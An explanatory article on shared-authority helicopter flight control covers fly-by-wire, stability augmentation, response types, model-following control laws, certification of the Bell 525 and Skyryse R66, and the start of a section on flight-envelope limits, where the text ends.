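# Shared-authority flight control: human intent, automatic stabilisation and envelope protection, and how they are certified

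## How authority is divided between pilot and flight computer

In shared-authority flight control, the pilot decides what an aircraft should do and a computer works out how the control surfaces or rotor blades must move to do it. The computer also keeps the aircraft steady between commands and holds back commands that would take it past its limits. This is usually done with fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's inputs go to the computer as electrical signals and the computer drives the actuators, the powered devices that move the blades or surfaces. Airbus dates the real arrival of digital fly-by-wire on its airliners to the A320 in 1988. Civil helicopters have taken much longer. The Bell 525, a twin-engine helicopter for up to 19 passengers, was still awaiting approval in August 2026, when Australian Flying's *Relentless out in the cold as certification nears* (2026) described it as the likely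 first commercial helicopter with such controls. The other main case is the Robinson R66, a five-seat helicopter whose mechanical controls the Californian company Skyryse replaces with its own system, SkyOS.

Suppose a pilot in level flight pushes the stick of a standard R66 fully forward. Rods connect the stick to the rotor, so the rotor tilts as far as the rods allow. The nose drops sharply and everyone on board feels light in their seats, a condition pilots call low G. It can be fatal in a helicopter such as the R66, whose two-bladed rotor teeters on its mast like a seesaw. The tail rotor can still roll the fuselage, but the unloaded main rotor can't counter that roll. If the pilot moves the stick sideways to stop it, the rotor hub may swing into the mast and break the mast.

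In the Skyryse version, the same push only requests a nose-down attitude, and the computer moves the rotor to reach it, according to *Special Conditions*, a rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in May 2026. The computer limits how far it follows that request, even when the pilot pushes the stick all the way. Skyryse's *How SkyOS™ prevents low G mast bumping accidents in helicopters* lists the low-G pushover as an input that the system does not allow, and adds that the computer pitches the nose up if its sensors detect low G anyway. This is the maker's description of its own product, not a test result.

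Shared-authority flight control has two layers. In the upper layer, the pilot decides what the aircraft should do, such as go faster, turn left or stop over a spot. The lower layer is automatic and does two jobs. Stabilisation carries out the pilot's command despite gusts and the aircraft's own tendency to wander. Limit enforcement, or envelope protection, restricts the command when carrying it out fully would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, meaning the speeds, attitudes, loads, rotor speeds and powers within which it is approved to fly. Authority over stabilisation is rarely disputed, but pilot and computer can conflict over envelope protection, because the computer may stop the aircraft from doing what the pilot commanded.

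In *Skynet won't solve aviation's problems, humans will* (2024), Skyryse founder Mark Groden describes pilots as "making high-level decisions rather than controlling minute flight mechanics". "Dual-rail" is a handy description of this arrangement, but it is not an industry term. Regulators and engineers use "fly-by-wire" and "envelope protection", and "simplified flight controls" when the cockpit has fewer or easier controls than usual. US regulations also define "simplified flight controls".

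### Why a helicopter is hard to hold steady

A conventional helicopter has three main inceptors (sticks, levers or pedals through which a pilot gives control inputs). *Helicopter Flight Controls*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, explains what each one does.

The collective is a lever at the pilot's left side. Raising it increases the pitch angle of all the main rotor blades together, which increases lift. The cyclic is the stick between the pilot's knees. It reduces each blade's pitch on one side of the circle and increases it on the other, which tilts the spinning rotor disc so that part of the lift pulls the helicopter forward, back or sideways. Because the disc behaves like a gyroscope, each blade's pitch has to change roughly a quarter of a turn before the point where the blade should dip or rise. The pedals set the pitch of the tail rotor, whose sideways thrust stops the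 fuselage from spinning in the opposite direction to the main rotor.

A helicopter pilot who moves one control has to adjust the others. When the pilot raises the collective to climb, the blades meet more drag and the rotor starts to slow, so the engine has to deliver more power. (A governor does this automatically on turbine helicopters.) The extra power puts more torque on the fuselage, which swings the nose right if the rotor turns anticlockwise seen from above. The pilot presses the left pedal to counter the swing. This makes the tail rotor push harder sideways and the helicopter begins to drift, so the pilot tilts the rotor disc against the drift with the cyclic. Tilting the disc slightly reduces the lift holding the helicopter up, so the pilot has to raise the collective further. A trained pilot makes all these adjustments at once without thinking about them, and their size changes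 with speed and loading.

Cross-coupling is harder to manage because a helicopter, unlike most aeroplanes, does not tend to stay roughly where the pilot puts it. The US Helicopter Safety Team (USHST), a volunteer body from government and industry, notes in *Loss-of-Control In-Flight Mitigation through Installation of Stability Augmentation and Autopilot Systems* (2021) that a disoriented aeroplane pilot can let go of the controls and the aircraft will generally return to its last trimmed condition, while a helicopter has no such built-in tendency. Many helicopters also need hydraulic boosters to keep the stick forces manageable, and these remove the natural forces that might have helped the pilot feel where neutral was.

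A hovering helicopter tilted by an angle θ accelerates sideways at about g·tan θ, where g is the acceleration of gravity. One degree of tilt gives 0.17 metres per second squared, which is hard to feel, but if left uncorrected for ten seconds it produces a drift of 1.7 metres per second and a displacement of more than eight metres. To a first approximation, the stick sets how fast the tilt changes rather than the tilt itself, so the pilot controls position through a chain of delays and must start removing each correction before it has visibly worked.

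A pilot flying without automatic stabilisation depends on seeing the world outside. *Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters* (Friesen, 2023) reports a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which pilots could hold a hover when they saw the world outside, but not when they used an instrument-panel display that in theory gave them all the data they needed. Cloud, darkness and blown dust take that view away. USHST analysts found that half of the 104 fatal US helicopter accidents they examined from 2009 to 2013 fell into three categories: loss of control in flight, unintended flight into cloud, and collisions during deliberate low flying. Those 52 accidents killed 104 people. The figures show where an unaided pilot is vulnerable, but not how many of those people an automatic stabiliser would have saved, and the team was writing to encourage the fitting of such devices.

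### From linkages to full authority

Control authority is the share of an actuator's full travel that a given source, human or automatic, can command. With purely mechanical controls, the pilot has all of it. The stick's position determines the rotor's position through gearing, and the pilot can judge how much control remains by how far the stick is from its stop.

Regulation did much to bring flight computers into helicopters. The US helicopter rules of 1965 had no standards for flying on instruments, so every helicopter had to stay in visual conditions. In 1983 the FAA added standards for trim and stability in cloud, which manufacturers have traditionally met with an automatic flight control system. The simplest form is stability augmentation, in which sensors measure how fast the aircraft is pitching, rolling or yawing and the system makes small opposing control movements to damp the motion.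 More capable versions also hold an attitude. The line between augmentation and an autopilot can be unclear. *Piloted Simulation of Helicopter Advanced Flight Control Systems and Tradeoff with Displays* (Hoh, Arencibia and Heffley, 2020) classes a system as augmentation if it operates while the pilot flies with the stick, lever and pedals, and as an autopilot if the pilot flies through buttons and switches.

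The flight computer moves the controls through two kinds of actuator. A series actuator sits in the linkage between stick and rotor and lengthens or shortens it. It acts quickly without moving the stick, and according to USHST it typically commands only 5 to 10 percent of the control travel. A parallel actuator moves the stick itself. It can command the full travel, but slowly, and the pilot must be able to overpower it fairly easily. *Attitude And Airspeed Hold* gives a limit of 10 percent of travel per second for the parallel actuators on one helicopter in a US Navy training manual. At that limit, a runaway actuator would need at least ten seconds to go from one stop to the other, and the stick would move under the pilot's hand throughout.

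Many helicopters use both series and parallel actuators. On the EH101, a large Anglo-Italian helicopter, Fenton, Rawnsley and colleagues at Smiths Industries used fast series actuators to suppress disturbances and slow parallel ones to retrim the aircraft. If a steady disturbance pushes a series actuator to the end of its short travel, it has no travel left to counter the next gust. The parallel actuator therefore shifts the trim position until the series actuator is back near the middle of its range.

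The actuator that stabilises the aircraft is given little authority because of the risk of a hardover, a fault that drives an actuator to the end of its travel at full speed. If the actuator can move the controls through only a tenth of their travel, the pilot can cancel the fault with a modest movement of the stick, but may be unable to do so if it can move them through the full travel. This limit is mechanical, so it works whatever the software does, and designers still rely on it. Eşer, Yıldız and Türe (2024), in *Redundancy in Automatic Flight Control System Design for A General Purpose Helicopter*, describe a limited-authority system with two flight computers, flight-tested near Ankara, in which the pilot can override the autopilot at any time by moving the controls.

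The Airbus H160 goes further without becoming fly-by-wire. Its autopilot is always on, and the pilot flies through it, with no option to fly without it. The pilot can still make the helicopter do anything it is capable of, and it holds its flight path and speed when the pilot lets go of the controls. Double-clicking a button on the cyclic brings it to straight and level flight, or to a hover if it is near the ground. AIN's trade-press article *Airbus H160 Pioneers Flight Control Safety Features* quotes Airbus test pilot Olivier Gensse on what happens if the automatic system stops: "with two autopilots, that failure never happens". Regulators require numbers rather than a claim of "never", and those numbers are discussed below.

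Full-authority fly-by-wire removes the mechanical linkage. Both the 525 and the Skyryse R66 have what the FAA calls four-axis full-authority digital systems, which control pitch, roll, yaw and collective. The computer can command every position the actuators can reach, and the pilot's inputs affect them only through the control law, the algorithm that turns inputs and sensor readings into actuator commands. Bell argues that this reduces pilot workload. *The Bell 525 Relentless, The World's First "Next Generation" Fly-by-Wire Commercial Helicopter* (2014) cites safety reviews that found human factors and situational awareness to be the leading cause of helicopter accidents. Bell's control law leader told AIN (2015) that pushing the 525's stick forward or back directly controls speed, so the pilot no longer has to work out the pitch angle that would produce it. Skyryse has replaced the cyclic,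 collective and pedals with one stick. An AIN writer (2024) who tried it in a simulator thought this was "exactly how a helicopter ought to fly".

Full authority also makes firm limits possible, because a stabiliser that commands only a tenth of the control travel cannot stop a pilot who commands the rest. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2018) for the fly-by-wire 525 describe protection features that prevent both the pilot and the autopilot from giving commands that would force the helicopter past its structural, aerodynamic or operating limits.

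The disadvantage is the loss of a mechanical safeguard. Hoh and colleagues note that a helicopter with good augmentation is at least as stable as the aeroplanes people commonly fly in cloud without an autopilot, but that losing the augmentation can be far more critical in the helicopter. An aeroplane is often still stable without its stabilising computer, whereas a helicopter returns to the unaugmented behaviour described in the previous section, possibly while in cloud. If the control rods are gone, the pilot also needs at least one working computer to move the rotor at all.

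### Fixed, adaptive and learned control

People in this field use "AI" to mean several quite different things. Where a controller's parameters came from matters more than whether the label fits.

In a fixed control law, engineers choose them. A simple law for holding pitch attitude might be

δ = K₁(θ_c − θ) − K₂q

where δ is the actuator command, θ_c the commanded attitude, θ the measured one and q the rate at which the nose is moving. The first gain, K₁, decides how hard the system pushes towards the commanded attitude. The second, K₂, decides how strongly it resists motion, so that the nose does not overshoot. On the EH101, Fenton and colleagues derived gains of this kind with root locus, a classical method that traces how a system's stability changes as a gain increases. Fixed does not have to mean constant. A law may use one gain at 40 knots and another at 140, as long as the engineers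 wrote down the schedule beforehand and could test it.

An adaptive law changes its own gains in flight. It compares the aircraft's response with the response predicted by a reference model, and adjusts the gains to reduce the difference. Engineers write the adjustment rule, but they do not know in advance what the gains will be an hour after take-off. Adaptation is useful if the aircraft has changed in a way nobody planned for, but it makes it harder to show that every combination of gains is safe.

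A learned component gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. A neural network may contain thousands or many millions of numbers, none of which an engineer picked. It may keep learning in service, but if the developers freeze it after training, it does not adapt, and on ordinary, well-controlled hardware it always gives the same output for the same input.

Skyryse's description of its product obscures that last point. In *Generative AI won't make flying safer, but this AI will*, Groden (2024) calls SkyOS "Deterministic Expert AI", a system with a defined set of rules that produces the same output for the same input, and contrasts it with generative AI. At an industry convention that year, Groden said that AI is as broad a term as "software" and divided it into deterministic and non-deterministic kinds (NBAA, 2024). But determinism does not distinguish written controllers from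 learned ones, since a frozen network can also be deterministic. The defined set of rules is the more informative part of Groden's description. Rules that people wrote, even rules distilled from expert pilots, make a fixed control law in the sense used here, and most control engineers would not call it AI.

Skyryse (2025) also announced a product with a learned component, an assistant called Skylar that adds a large language model to SkyOS. Skylar transcribes air traffic control messages, suggests replies and helps with planning. It does not stabilise the helicopter, but it can propose manoeuvres based on a controller's instructions. If a controller says to climb to 3,000 feet, Skylar proposes the climb, the pilot can accept it with one swipe, and SkyOS's rule-based automatic flight functions then carry it out.

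*525 Aircraft Zero, The Relentless Advanced Systems Integration Lab* (2015) describes a ground laboratory that supported the Bell 525's control laws from initial design onwards. The FAA says these laws "change as the limit is approached or exceeded". The limits are predetermined, so this probably refers to a switch that engineers wrote in advance rather than to adaptation in flight. The FAA's published conditions for the two helicopters mention neither in-flight adaptation nor training on data.

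The public evidence suggests that both machines use fixed control laws, but that evidence is limited. When a commenter asked the FAA to publish a description of the R66's control architecture and control laws, the agency declined because the information is proprietary. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on Skyryse's own account of its system.

### The vocabulary of approval

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft model's design. Bell applied for one for its 525 helicopter in December 2011. A supplemental type certificate approves a major change to an already certified design, and the applicant need not be the original manufacturer. Skyryse applied for one in April 2023 to put its system into Robinson's R66 helicopter. The 525 falls under Part 29 of the US regulations, which covers transport helicopters, and the R66 falls under Part 27, which covers smaller ones.

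Both rulebooks were developed around mechanical controls. When they lack an adequate standard for a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one model intended to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For example, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), proposed in August 2026, covers control margin awareness. The existing rule relies on pilots being able to tell how much control is left from how close the stick is to its stop. Without a mechanical link, they may not be able to, so the FAA proposes to require that the system make the crew aware of how much control is left.

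A requirement of that sort specifies what the aircraft must achieve. The means of compliance is the method the applicant agrees with the regulator for showing that the aircraft achieves it, usually a combination of analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests. USHST advises applicants with new technology to expect to know more about it than the FAA does, and to propose their own method.

Safety analysis then sorts failures by their consequences, and the worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's work, and its probability is conventionally limited to about one in a thousand per flight hour. A major failure significantly reduces margins or the aircraft's capabilities, and the limit is about one in 100,000. A hazardous failure reduces them severely and may seriously injure or kill a few of the people on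 board, so the limit is about one in ten million. A catastrophic failure typically destroys the aircraft or kills many people, and the limit is about one in a billion, which regulators call "extremely improbable". FAA policy relaxes these limits for some equipment on smaller helicopters, and neither of the agency's 2026 documents on the R66 gives a figure.

No one can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by flying. At that rate, a thousand helicopters each flying a thousand hours a year would suffer one such failure in a thousand years. Applicants have to argue from the design instead, and there are two basic ways to do so. One is to make the failure less severe. The 10 percent actuator does this, because a hardover the pilot can always recover from is not catastrophic and is therefore allowed to happen more often. This option is largely unavailable for a full-authority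 system, so its designers must make the failure rarer by duplicating computers, sensors and actuators. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. That calculation doesn't hold if both channels run the same software with the same mistake in it, because their failures are then not independent. For that reason, Eşer and colleagues put dissimilar processors with different operating systems inside each of their flight computers, even though the pilot can still overpower the system by hand.

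## How a stick movement becomes a motion of the aircraft

When rods join the stick to the rotor, a stick position can only command a particular blade pitch. A flight computer lets designers choose what a steady stick displacement commands, and engineers call this choice the response type. The US Army's 2000 handling specification for helicopters, *ADS-33E-PRF*, defines the common response types and ranks them from least to most stabilisation.

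### What a held stick commands

Under rate command, holding the stick to one side makes the helicopter roll at a steady rate. If a small displacement commands 5 degrees per second, the helicopter has banked 10 degrees after two seconds and is still rolling. When the pilot centres the stick, the rolling stops but the bank remains, and removing it takes an equal push the other way. The computer damps the motion for the pilot, who still has to manage the tilt, the speed that results from it and the position that results from the speed. In plain rate command, a gust can also change the bank angle, while rate command with attitude hold restores it. The specification classes as rate any response that does not meet the definitions of the more helpful types, which includes the response of a helicopter with no augmentation.

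To check attitude hold, testers simulate a gust by injecting a short pulse directly into the actuator, because the computer could treat a pulse through the stick as a pilot's command. The nose has to return to within one degree of where it was, or within a tenth of the disturbance if that is larger. This has to take less than 20 seconds when the pilot can see well, and less than 10 when the pilot can't.

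With attitude command and attitude hold, the stick sets the helicopter's tilt angle. A steady push gives a steady nose-down angle, and when the pilot lets go, the helicopter normally returns to its trimmed attitude. The pilot no longer has to stop each rotation with an opposite movement. But a steady 6-degree tilt in a hover still accelerates the helicopter at about one metre per second squared, so the pilot has to judge when to remove the tilt. *ADS-33E-PRF* requires a separate trim control because the pilot would otherwise have to keep applying force to the stick throughout a long cruise.

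With translational rate command, the stick sets speed over the ground. Near the hover, a steady push might command 5 knots forward, and releasing the stick commands a stop. The computer works out the tilt, lowering the nose to get moving, bringing it back towards level at the commanded speed and raising it to stop. If the system includes position hold, the helicopter then stays over the spot, and the pilot no longer has to watch for drift or lean the rotor into the wind. In the Army's test of position hold, the helicopter must turn through 360 degrees in a steady wind of up to 35 knots without leaving a circle 10 feet across, with the pilot's hand off the pitch and roll controls. The most agile types must do this within 10 seconds.

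This help can limit how the pilot manoeuvres. A computer that uses pitch to control speed can't also let the pilot aim the nose freely, and the specification recommends against translational rate command for pointing. It also warns that in good visibility a more stabilised response type must not prevent the helicopter from making the larger manoeuvres it needs.

*Versatile Offline Simulation Tool for Systems Design* (Binet, 2021) describes a French simulator of a civil tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel between helicopter and aeroplane positions. In one of the simulator's five response types, the stick commands an acceleration, and the aircraft holds the speed it has reached when the pilot lets go. Height and heading have their own response types. For example, displacing the lever may command a steady climb, and releasing it may make the aircraft hold its present height.

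With path or waypoint commands, the pilot specifies a result, such as an altitude, a heading or a route, instead of giving continuous inputs. One mode on the French tiltrotor climbs from the hover at 1,000 feet per minute to a height of 200 feet while accelerating to 80 knots, then automatically holds speed, heading and vertical speed. The pilot chooses the target and checks that the aircraft is flying towards it. The pilot does not need to hold the stick, and moving it usually means that the pilot wants to intervene. Binet reports that most modern helicopter assistance systems allow this through a "fly through" function, which suspends the automatic hold while the pilot moves the stick.

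### From the stick to the actuator

Explicit model following is a widely used way to produce these responses. Engineers write an equation for the response they want the pilot to feel, and the computer makes the aircraft copy that response.

Sensors first measure the stick's displacement, d, as a fraction of full travel. The command model then turns d into a smooth target attitude, a, which changes with time. For attitude command a common form is

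a″ + 2ζωa′ + ω²a = ω²Kd

where a′ is the rate at which the target attitude changes and a″ is its acceleration. K is the attitude that full stick would command. The frequency ω sets how quick the response is, and the damping ratio ζ sets how readily it settles. Once everything is steady, a′ and a″ are zero and the equation reduces to a = Kd.

If K = 60 degrees per full stick, ω = 2 radians per second and ζ = 0.8, and the pilot moves the stick a tenth of its travel and holds it there, the target settles at 60 × 0.1 = 6 degrees. It starts from rest with an acceleration of ω²Kd, or 24 degrees per second squared, and passes 4 degrees after about one second. It peaks at π/(ω√(1−ζ²)), or about 2.6 seconds. The overshoot is e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)), or about 1.5 percent, which puts the peak at 6.09 degrees. Few pilots would notice the overshoot. Doubling ω would halve the time to the peak but quadruple the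 initial acceleration, which the rotor has to supply.

The next stage calculates which actuator movement would make the real helicopter follow a. This takes a mathematical model of the helicopter, run backwards. In a much simplified version,

θ″ = −cθ′ + bδ

where θ is the helicopter's actual pitch attitude and δ is the actuator movement. The constant b is the angular acceleration produced by each unit of actuator movement, and c is the natural damping. Solving for δ, with the target in place of the actual attitude, gives the feed-forward command:

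δ_ff = (a″ + ca′)/b

If the model were perfect and the air were still, this alone would make the helicopter follow the target attitude, and the computer would not need to measure the helicopter's motion.

In practice the load varies, fuel burns off and the wind blows. The computer therefore measures the error e = a − θ and adds a feedback correction:

δ_fb = (K_P e + K_D e′)/b

The actuator receives the sum of the two commands. Putting that sum into the helicopter model, along with a gust that gives the nose an angular acceleration w, leaves

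e″ + (c + K_D)e′ + K_P e = −w

The stick displacement d has dropped out, so engineers can shape the response to the pilot through the command model and the response to gusts separately through the feedback gains. If a steady gust adds an angular acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared and K_P is 4, the nose settles half a degree from its target. Designers usually add a third feedback term that accumulates the error over time and removes this offset.

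Saetti (2025), in *Redundant Control Allocation Strategies for the RACER Compound Rotorcraft Configuration*, values the same independence in dynamic inversion, a close relative of explicit model following. Explicit model following typically uses a simplified inverse and changes its gains with flight condition, whereas dynamic inversion puts most of that variation into the aircraft model. Saetti stored the model's coefficients at 20-knot intervals from hover to top speed. He simulated an aircraft resembling Airbus's RACER, an experimental helicopter with a wing and two pusher propellers, and estimated its properties from public drawings and other rotorcraft.

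Saetti's controller also shows how response types can be nested. An inner loop does attitude command, much as in the equations above. An outer loop compares commanded and actual ground speed and sends the inner loop the pitch and roll attitudes that should eliminate the difference. Translational rate command is attitude command with a speed controller supplying the attitudes that the pilot would otherwise supply. Because the pilot commands a speed rather than an attitude, the computer can produce that speed by other means. In Saetti's simulations, shifting some of the control effort to the propellers reduced pitching during acceleration and deceleration, with comparable accuracy.

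Raising K_P would shrink the errors further, but delay soon limits the benefit. Suppose the delays in the sensors, filters, computers and actuators add up to 0.1 second. With K_P at 4, the loop works at about 2 radians per second, and the delay is only about 11 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. With K_P at 100, the loop works at about 10 radians per second, and the same delay is 57 degrees. Much of the correction is then based on an error that has already changed, and at a high enough gain the corrections amplify the motion they should be stopping.

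The rotor also adds lag, because the disc takes a moment to tilt and the fuselage follows the disc. Controller designers commonly leave the rotor's fast motions out of the model to keep the mathematics manageable, as Saetti did, so the inverse does not match the real helicopter at high frequencies. Actuators also have limited speed and travel. A higher gain cannot raise an actuator's maximum speed and only makes the actuator reach it on smaller errors. The pilot's corrections can become part of the resulting oscillation, which a later section covers.

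### When the same stick position changes its meaning

No single response type suits the whole speed range. Close to the ground, the pilot cares about motion relative to a landing spot. In cruise, the forces on the rotor and tail depend on speed through the air, and banking makes the helicopter turn instead of slide sideways. *ADS-33E-PRF* sets separate requirements for ground speeds above and below 45 knots.

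The response type can therefore change while the pilot's hand is still. Suppose a pilot who is slowing down holds the stick slightly forward. That position might command 3 degrees nose-down above the changeover speed and a groundspeed of 10 knots below it. If the switch happened all at once at 45 knots, the aircraft would go from holding a nose-down attitude to trying to lose 35 knots, and the nose would rise although the pilot had not moved the stick.

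To soften this, the computer can blend the old and new commands, gradually shifting the weight to the new one. The Army specification requires this blend to be essentially linear in time and to last between 2 and 10 seconds when the helicopter is slowing down, or between 2 and 5 seconds when it is speeding up. Blending prevents a jolt, but the pilot can still be surprised afterwards, because letting go of the stick may now stop the helicopter instead of leaving it cruising as before. The specification therefore also requires a clear indication of the response type in use. Near the ground, the pilot must be able to read it without looking far from the view ahead or refocusing.

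Civil regulators face the same problem with the R66. In April 2026 the FAA proposed requiring the Skyryse version to show the pilot its current mode of operation, and to have controls, indications and alerts that minimise confusion, including after a failure has reduced the system's functions. The existing rule, from 1964, relies on the pilot feeling what a mechanical system is doing.

The National Research Council Canada has worked on mode changes with its fly-by-wire Bell 412 for years. HeliHub's *Canada's NRC develops revolutionary control system for fly-by-wire helicopters* (2011) describes a control law intended to give stability or agility as the situation required, without the pilot selecting a mode. One pilot who flew it said they "wouldn't want to fly any other way", which is encouraging but is not the result of a controlled test.

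The council's more recent work makes the modes explicit. The Bell 412 can now fly missions automatically, and its pilot and flight computer may both try to control it at once. *Methodology to Develop a Discrete-Event Supervisory Controller for an Autonomous Helicopter Flight* (2025) describes a program called the Supervisor, which tracks the mission and allocates control. Its engineers built it from separate modules, each with a list of named states. Every state has a lifetime, and the module leaves it when that time runs out or when a particular message arrives. Another rule covers the case where both happen at once. According to the paper, a common alternative is a mass of "if-else" conditions, which makes it hard to see what state the system is in and means that adding one state may upset others. The team ran the same models first in a simulation and then on the helicopter.

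In *Mode-Change Philosophy and Implementation within a DEVS-Based Supervisory Controller for Autonomous Helicopter*, Winstanley and Borshchova (May 2026) added a Knobs Mode and a Sticks Mode to the controller, with a structured way of moving between these and the existing modes. The names suggest that the pilot dials in targets in Knobs Mode and flies by hand in Sticks Mode. Consistency was one of their aims, and they drew on a NASA design philosophy for flight guidance systems. An explicit list of permitted transitions lets engineers check that the software never enters a combination they didn't plan. Whether pilots find the mode changes less surprising would have to be tested with pilots.

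### How pilots rate the result

Test pilots usually rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). To reach a rating, the pilot decides in turn whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can do the task adequately with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. *ADS-33E-PRF* groups ratings of 1 to 3 as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2, and 7 and 8 as Level 3.

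A rating means little without a defined task, so the specification sets out manoeuvres in detail. In the hover test, the pilot approaches at 6 to 10 knots, below 20 feet, and stops over a marked point. For a scout or attack helicopter in good visibility, desired performance means settling within 3 seconds, then holding position to within 3 feet, height to within 2 feet and heading to within 5 degrees for at least 30 seconds. In poor visibility the pilot has 10 seconds to settle, but the desired accuracy is the same. At least three pilots fly each task, and the final rating is the average of their individual ratings.

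Engineers also predict the level from measurements such as bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the control can be moved back and forth before the aircraft lags too far behind. The Army requires both methods because the manoeuvres don't cover every mission and the data behind the predictions are incomplete.

For poor visibility, the specification starts with a test of how much the pilot can still see. At least three pilots fly tasks such as hovering, landing and sidestepping, using whatever displays and vision aids the helicopter will carry, and rate how well they can judge attitude and motion. Their test aircraft must offer no more than rate command and must be Level 1 when flown to the same standards in good visibility, so any difficulties in the dark are likely to come from the missing view rather than the helicopter. The worst average ratings place each task in one of three grades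 of "usable cue environment". Broadly, rate command is enough in the best grade, attitude command is the minimum in the middle one, and the worst requires translational rate command with position hold.

The specification's logic fits the Delft hover experiment described earlier, because the higher response types take over the corrections that pilots without an outside view couldn't make. However, the specification gives the requirement without the ratings that led to it, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

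A well-documented rating experiment examined how quickly the nose should turn. *Proposed Revisions to Aeronautical Design Standard* (Blanken, Tischler and colleagues, 2019) compared the predictions with pilots' ratings for ten aircraft and found the predictions too pessimistic for nine of them. The researchers then used a research Black Hawk with full-authority fly-by-wire at the right seat and ordinary mechanical controls for a safety pilot at the left. The computer followed explicit models, as described above. It used attitude command with velocity hold in pitch and roll, and switched automatically to position hold below 5 knots. The pedals commanded a rate of turn, and the helicopter held its heading when the pilot released them.

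Three test pilots flew a hovering turn while the computer held position and height. The researchers varied the yaw bandwidth between flights by changing the command model. At the lowest bandwidth, 0.236 radians per second, the average rating was 5.1. Above 0.6 the ratings were consistently Level 1, except at the highest bandwidth, 1.8, where pilots complained of a jerky ride. A line fitted through the results put the Level 1 boundary at about 0.5, compared with the existing requirement of 2.0.

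So for this class of task the Army had been asking for a response about four times as quick as pilots needed. Only three pilots took part, but Blanken and colleagues also drew on published tests of other helicopters when they proposed the new boundary. The result is a reason not to judge a control law by how sharply the aircraft responds. It doesn't show which response type works best in fog, because the flights varied the speed of the yaw response, not its type.

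The Army has since moved its requirements into a military specification, MIL-DTL-32742, *Handling Qualities for Military Rotorcraft* (2023), which covers land-based rotorcraft from scouts upwards. These are purchasing standards for military aircraft. The 525 and the R66 have to meet civil rules, which contain much less detail on response types.

### Two simplified cockpits

Once the stick no longer has to move the rotor mechanically, designers can replace the usual stick, lever and pedals. Skyryse pairs a single stick with two touchscreens, and the aim, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66*, is to simplify various flight tasks.

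The pilot gives commands at different levels. Evans reports in *One Touch to Takeoff*, an enthusiastic account of a 2025 company presentation, that the pilot can start the engine with one swipe of a finger and begin a hover with another. The second swipe requests a result, and the computer handles the lift-off that a pilot would otherwise fly with both hands and both feet. With the stick, the pilot works at a lower level and requests a pitch attitude. According to the FAA, when the pilot releases the stick in normal operation, the helicopter keeps the commanded flight path until the next command. In the textbook attitude command described above, releasing the stick instead brings back the trimmed attitude, so a pilot used to one system could easily misjudge the other. Evans quotes a Skyryse engineer as saying that the autopilot is "essentially always on".

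Airbus's Vertex project went further towards path commands. FlightGlobal reports that the company's innovation arm fitted cameras, a laser scanner, flight-control computers and a four-axis autopilot to an H130 light helicopter. The crew gave instructions on a touchscreen tablet, backed by a main display. The tablet also had two miniature joysticks in case vibration made the screen hard to use, but the crew didn't need them.

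In the final test, the helicopter flew a one-hour mission automatically from lift-off to landing. At the start of a flight, it taxied at a height of 7 feet along a corridor 2 metres wide. If the laser scanner detected an obstacle on the ground, the computer suggested another route and stopped the helicopter if the pilot did not select one. For landing, the pilot chose a site and the computer calculated the approach. The head of the project said the pilot had to approve suggested manoeuvres and could override them.

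A Vertex pilot mostly selects and supervises, whereas a Skyryse pilot still flies by hand between the automated parts. Vertex completed only about ten flights, each lasting about 60 to 90 minutes. They show that the equipment can fly such a mission, but so few flights by test crews can't show how ordinary pilots would handle an urgent route change. The account of Skyryse's interface comes from the company and contains no pilot ratings.

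### When the stick no longer shows speed

The response type also caused a legal problem for the Bell 525. Civil rules require static longitudinal stability, which for a helicopter with mechanical controls means the pilot must hold the stick forward to fly faster than the trimmed speed and back to fly slower. Testers keep the throttle and collective fixed and plot stick position against airspeed, and the slope must be positive.

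The 525 can't pass that test throughout its normal flight envelope, because its stick commands attitude. The pilot pushes, the computer lowers the nose, and when the pilot lets go the helicopter keeps the flight path it has been given. It may now be 20 knots faster with the stick back where it started, in which case the plotted line is flat. The FAA says that the 525's control laws produce neutral and even negative stability by the old definition. (In 2015 Bell's control law leader had described the stick as controlling speed directly. The control law may have changed since, or the two descriptions may apply to different conditions.)

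Stability under the old definition kept the aircraft from wandering if the pilot was briefly distracted, made it steadier in gusts, gave a predictable pitch response and kept the workload acceptable. A computer that holds the commanded path can do all of this even when the stick's position and force do not vary with speed. But the pilot then can no longer feel a change in speed through the stick.

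In May 2024 the FAA therefore proposed a special condition, which it has since issued in final form, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Bell must show "suitable" stability in any condition normally met in service, including disturbed air. It must do so mainly by showing that the control works in the expected sense, so that a push makes the helicopter go faster and a pull makes it go slower. Test pilots must also assess the workload, the cues available and how much they have to compensate for the aircraft. The FAA said it was concerned that the pilot of a highly computer-controlled helicopter may fall "out-of-sync" with it, make wrong inputs and lose control.

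The agency applied nearly the same wording to the Skyryse R66 in a rule that took effect on 5 June 2026. In both cases, the judgement of test pilots has largely replaced a measurable slope, and it is harder for outsiders to check. The Army had already adopted a looser slope requirement in 2000. *ADS-33E-PRF* accepts a steady stick force that stays at zero as speed rises, but not one that reverses.

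## How the limits of the flight envelope are set

Engineers must give a flight computer numerical limits before it can hold back a command. For a helicopter, these include the minimum rotor speed, the maximum gearbox torque and the maximum bank angle. Some limits protect against breakage within a second, and others against wear that takes years to show.

### What breaks, and how fast

Helicopter blades are flexible, and the centrifugal pull of their rotation keeps them nearly flat. That pull and the lift at a given blade angle both vary with the square of rotor speed, so a rotor at 77 percent of its normal speed has only 59 percent of each. When the rotor turns too slowly, the blades bend upwards and the pilot needs a larger blade angle to stay in the air. The larger angle adds drag, which slows the rotor further until the blades stall. After an engine failure in a light helicopter, this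 can take a second or two, which leaves the pilot little time to react. Too much rotor speed overloads the blade roots. At 110 percent of normal speed, the pull on them is 21 percent above normal.

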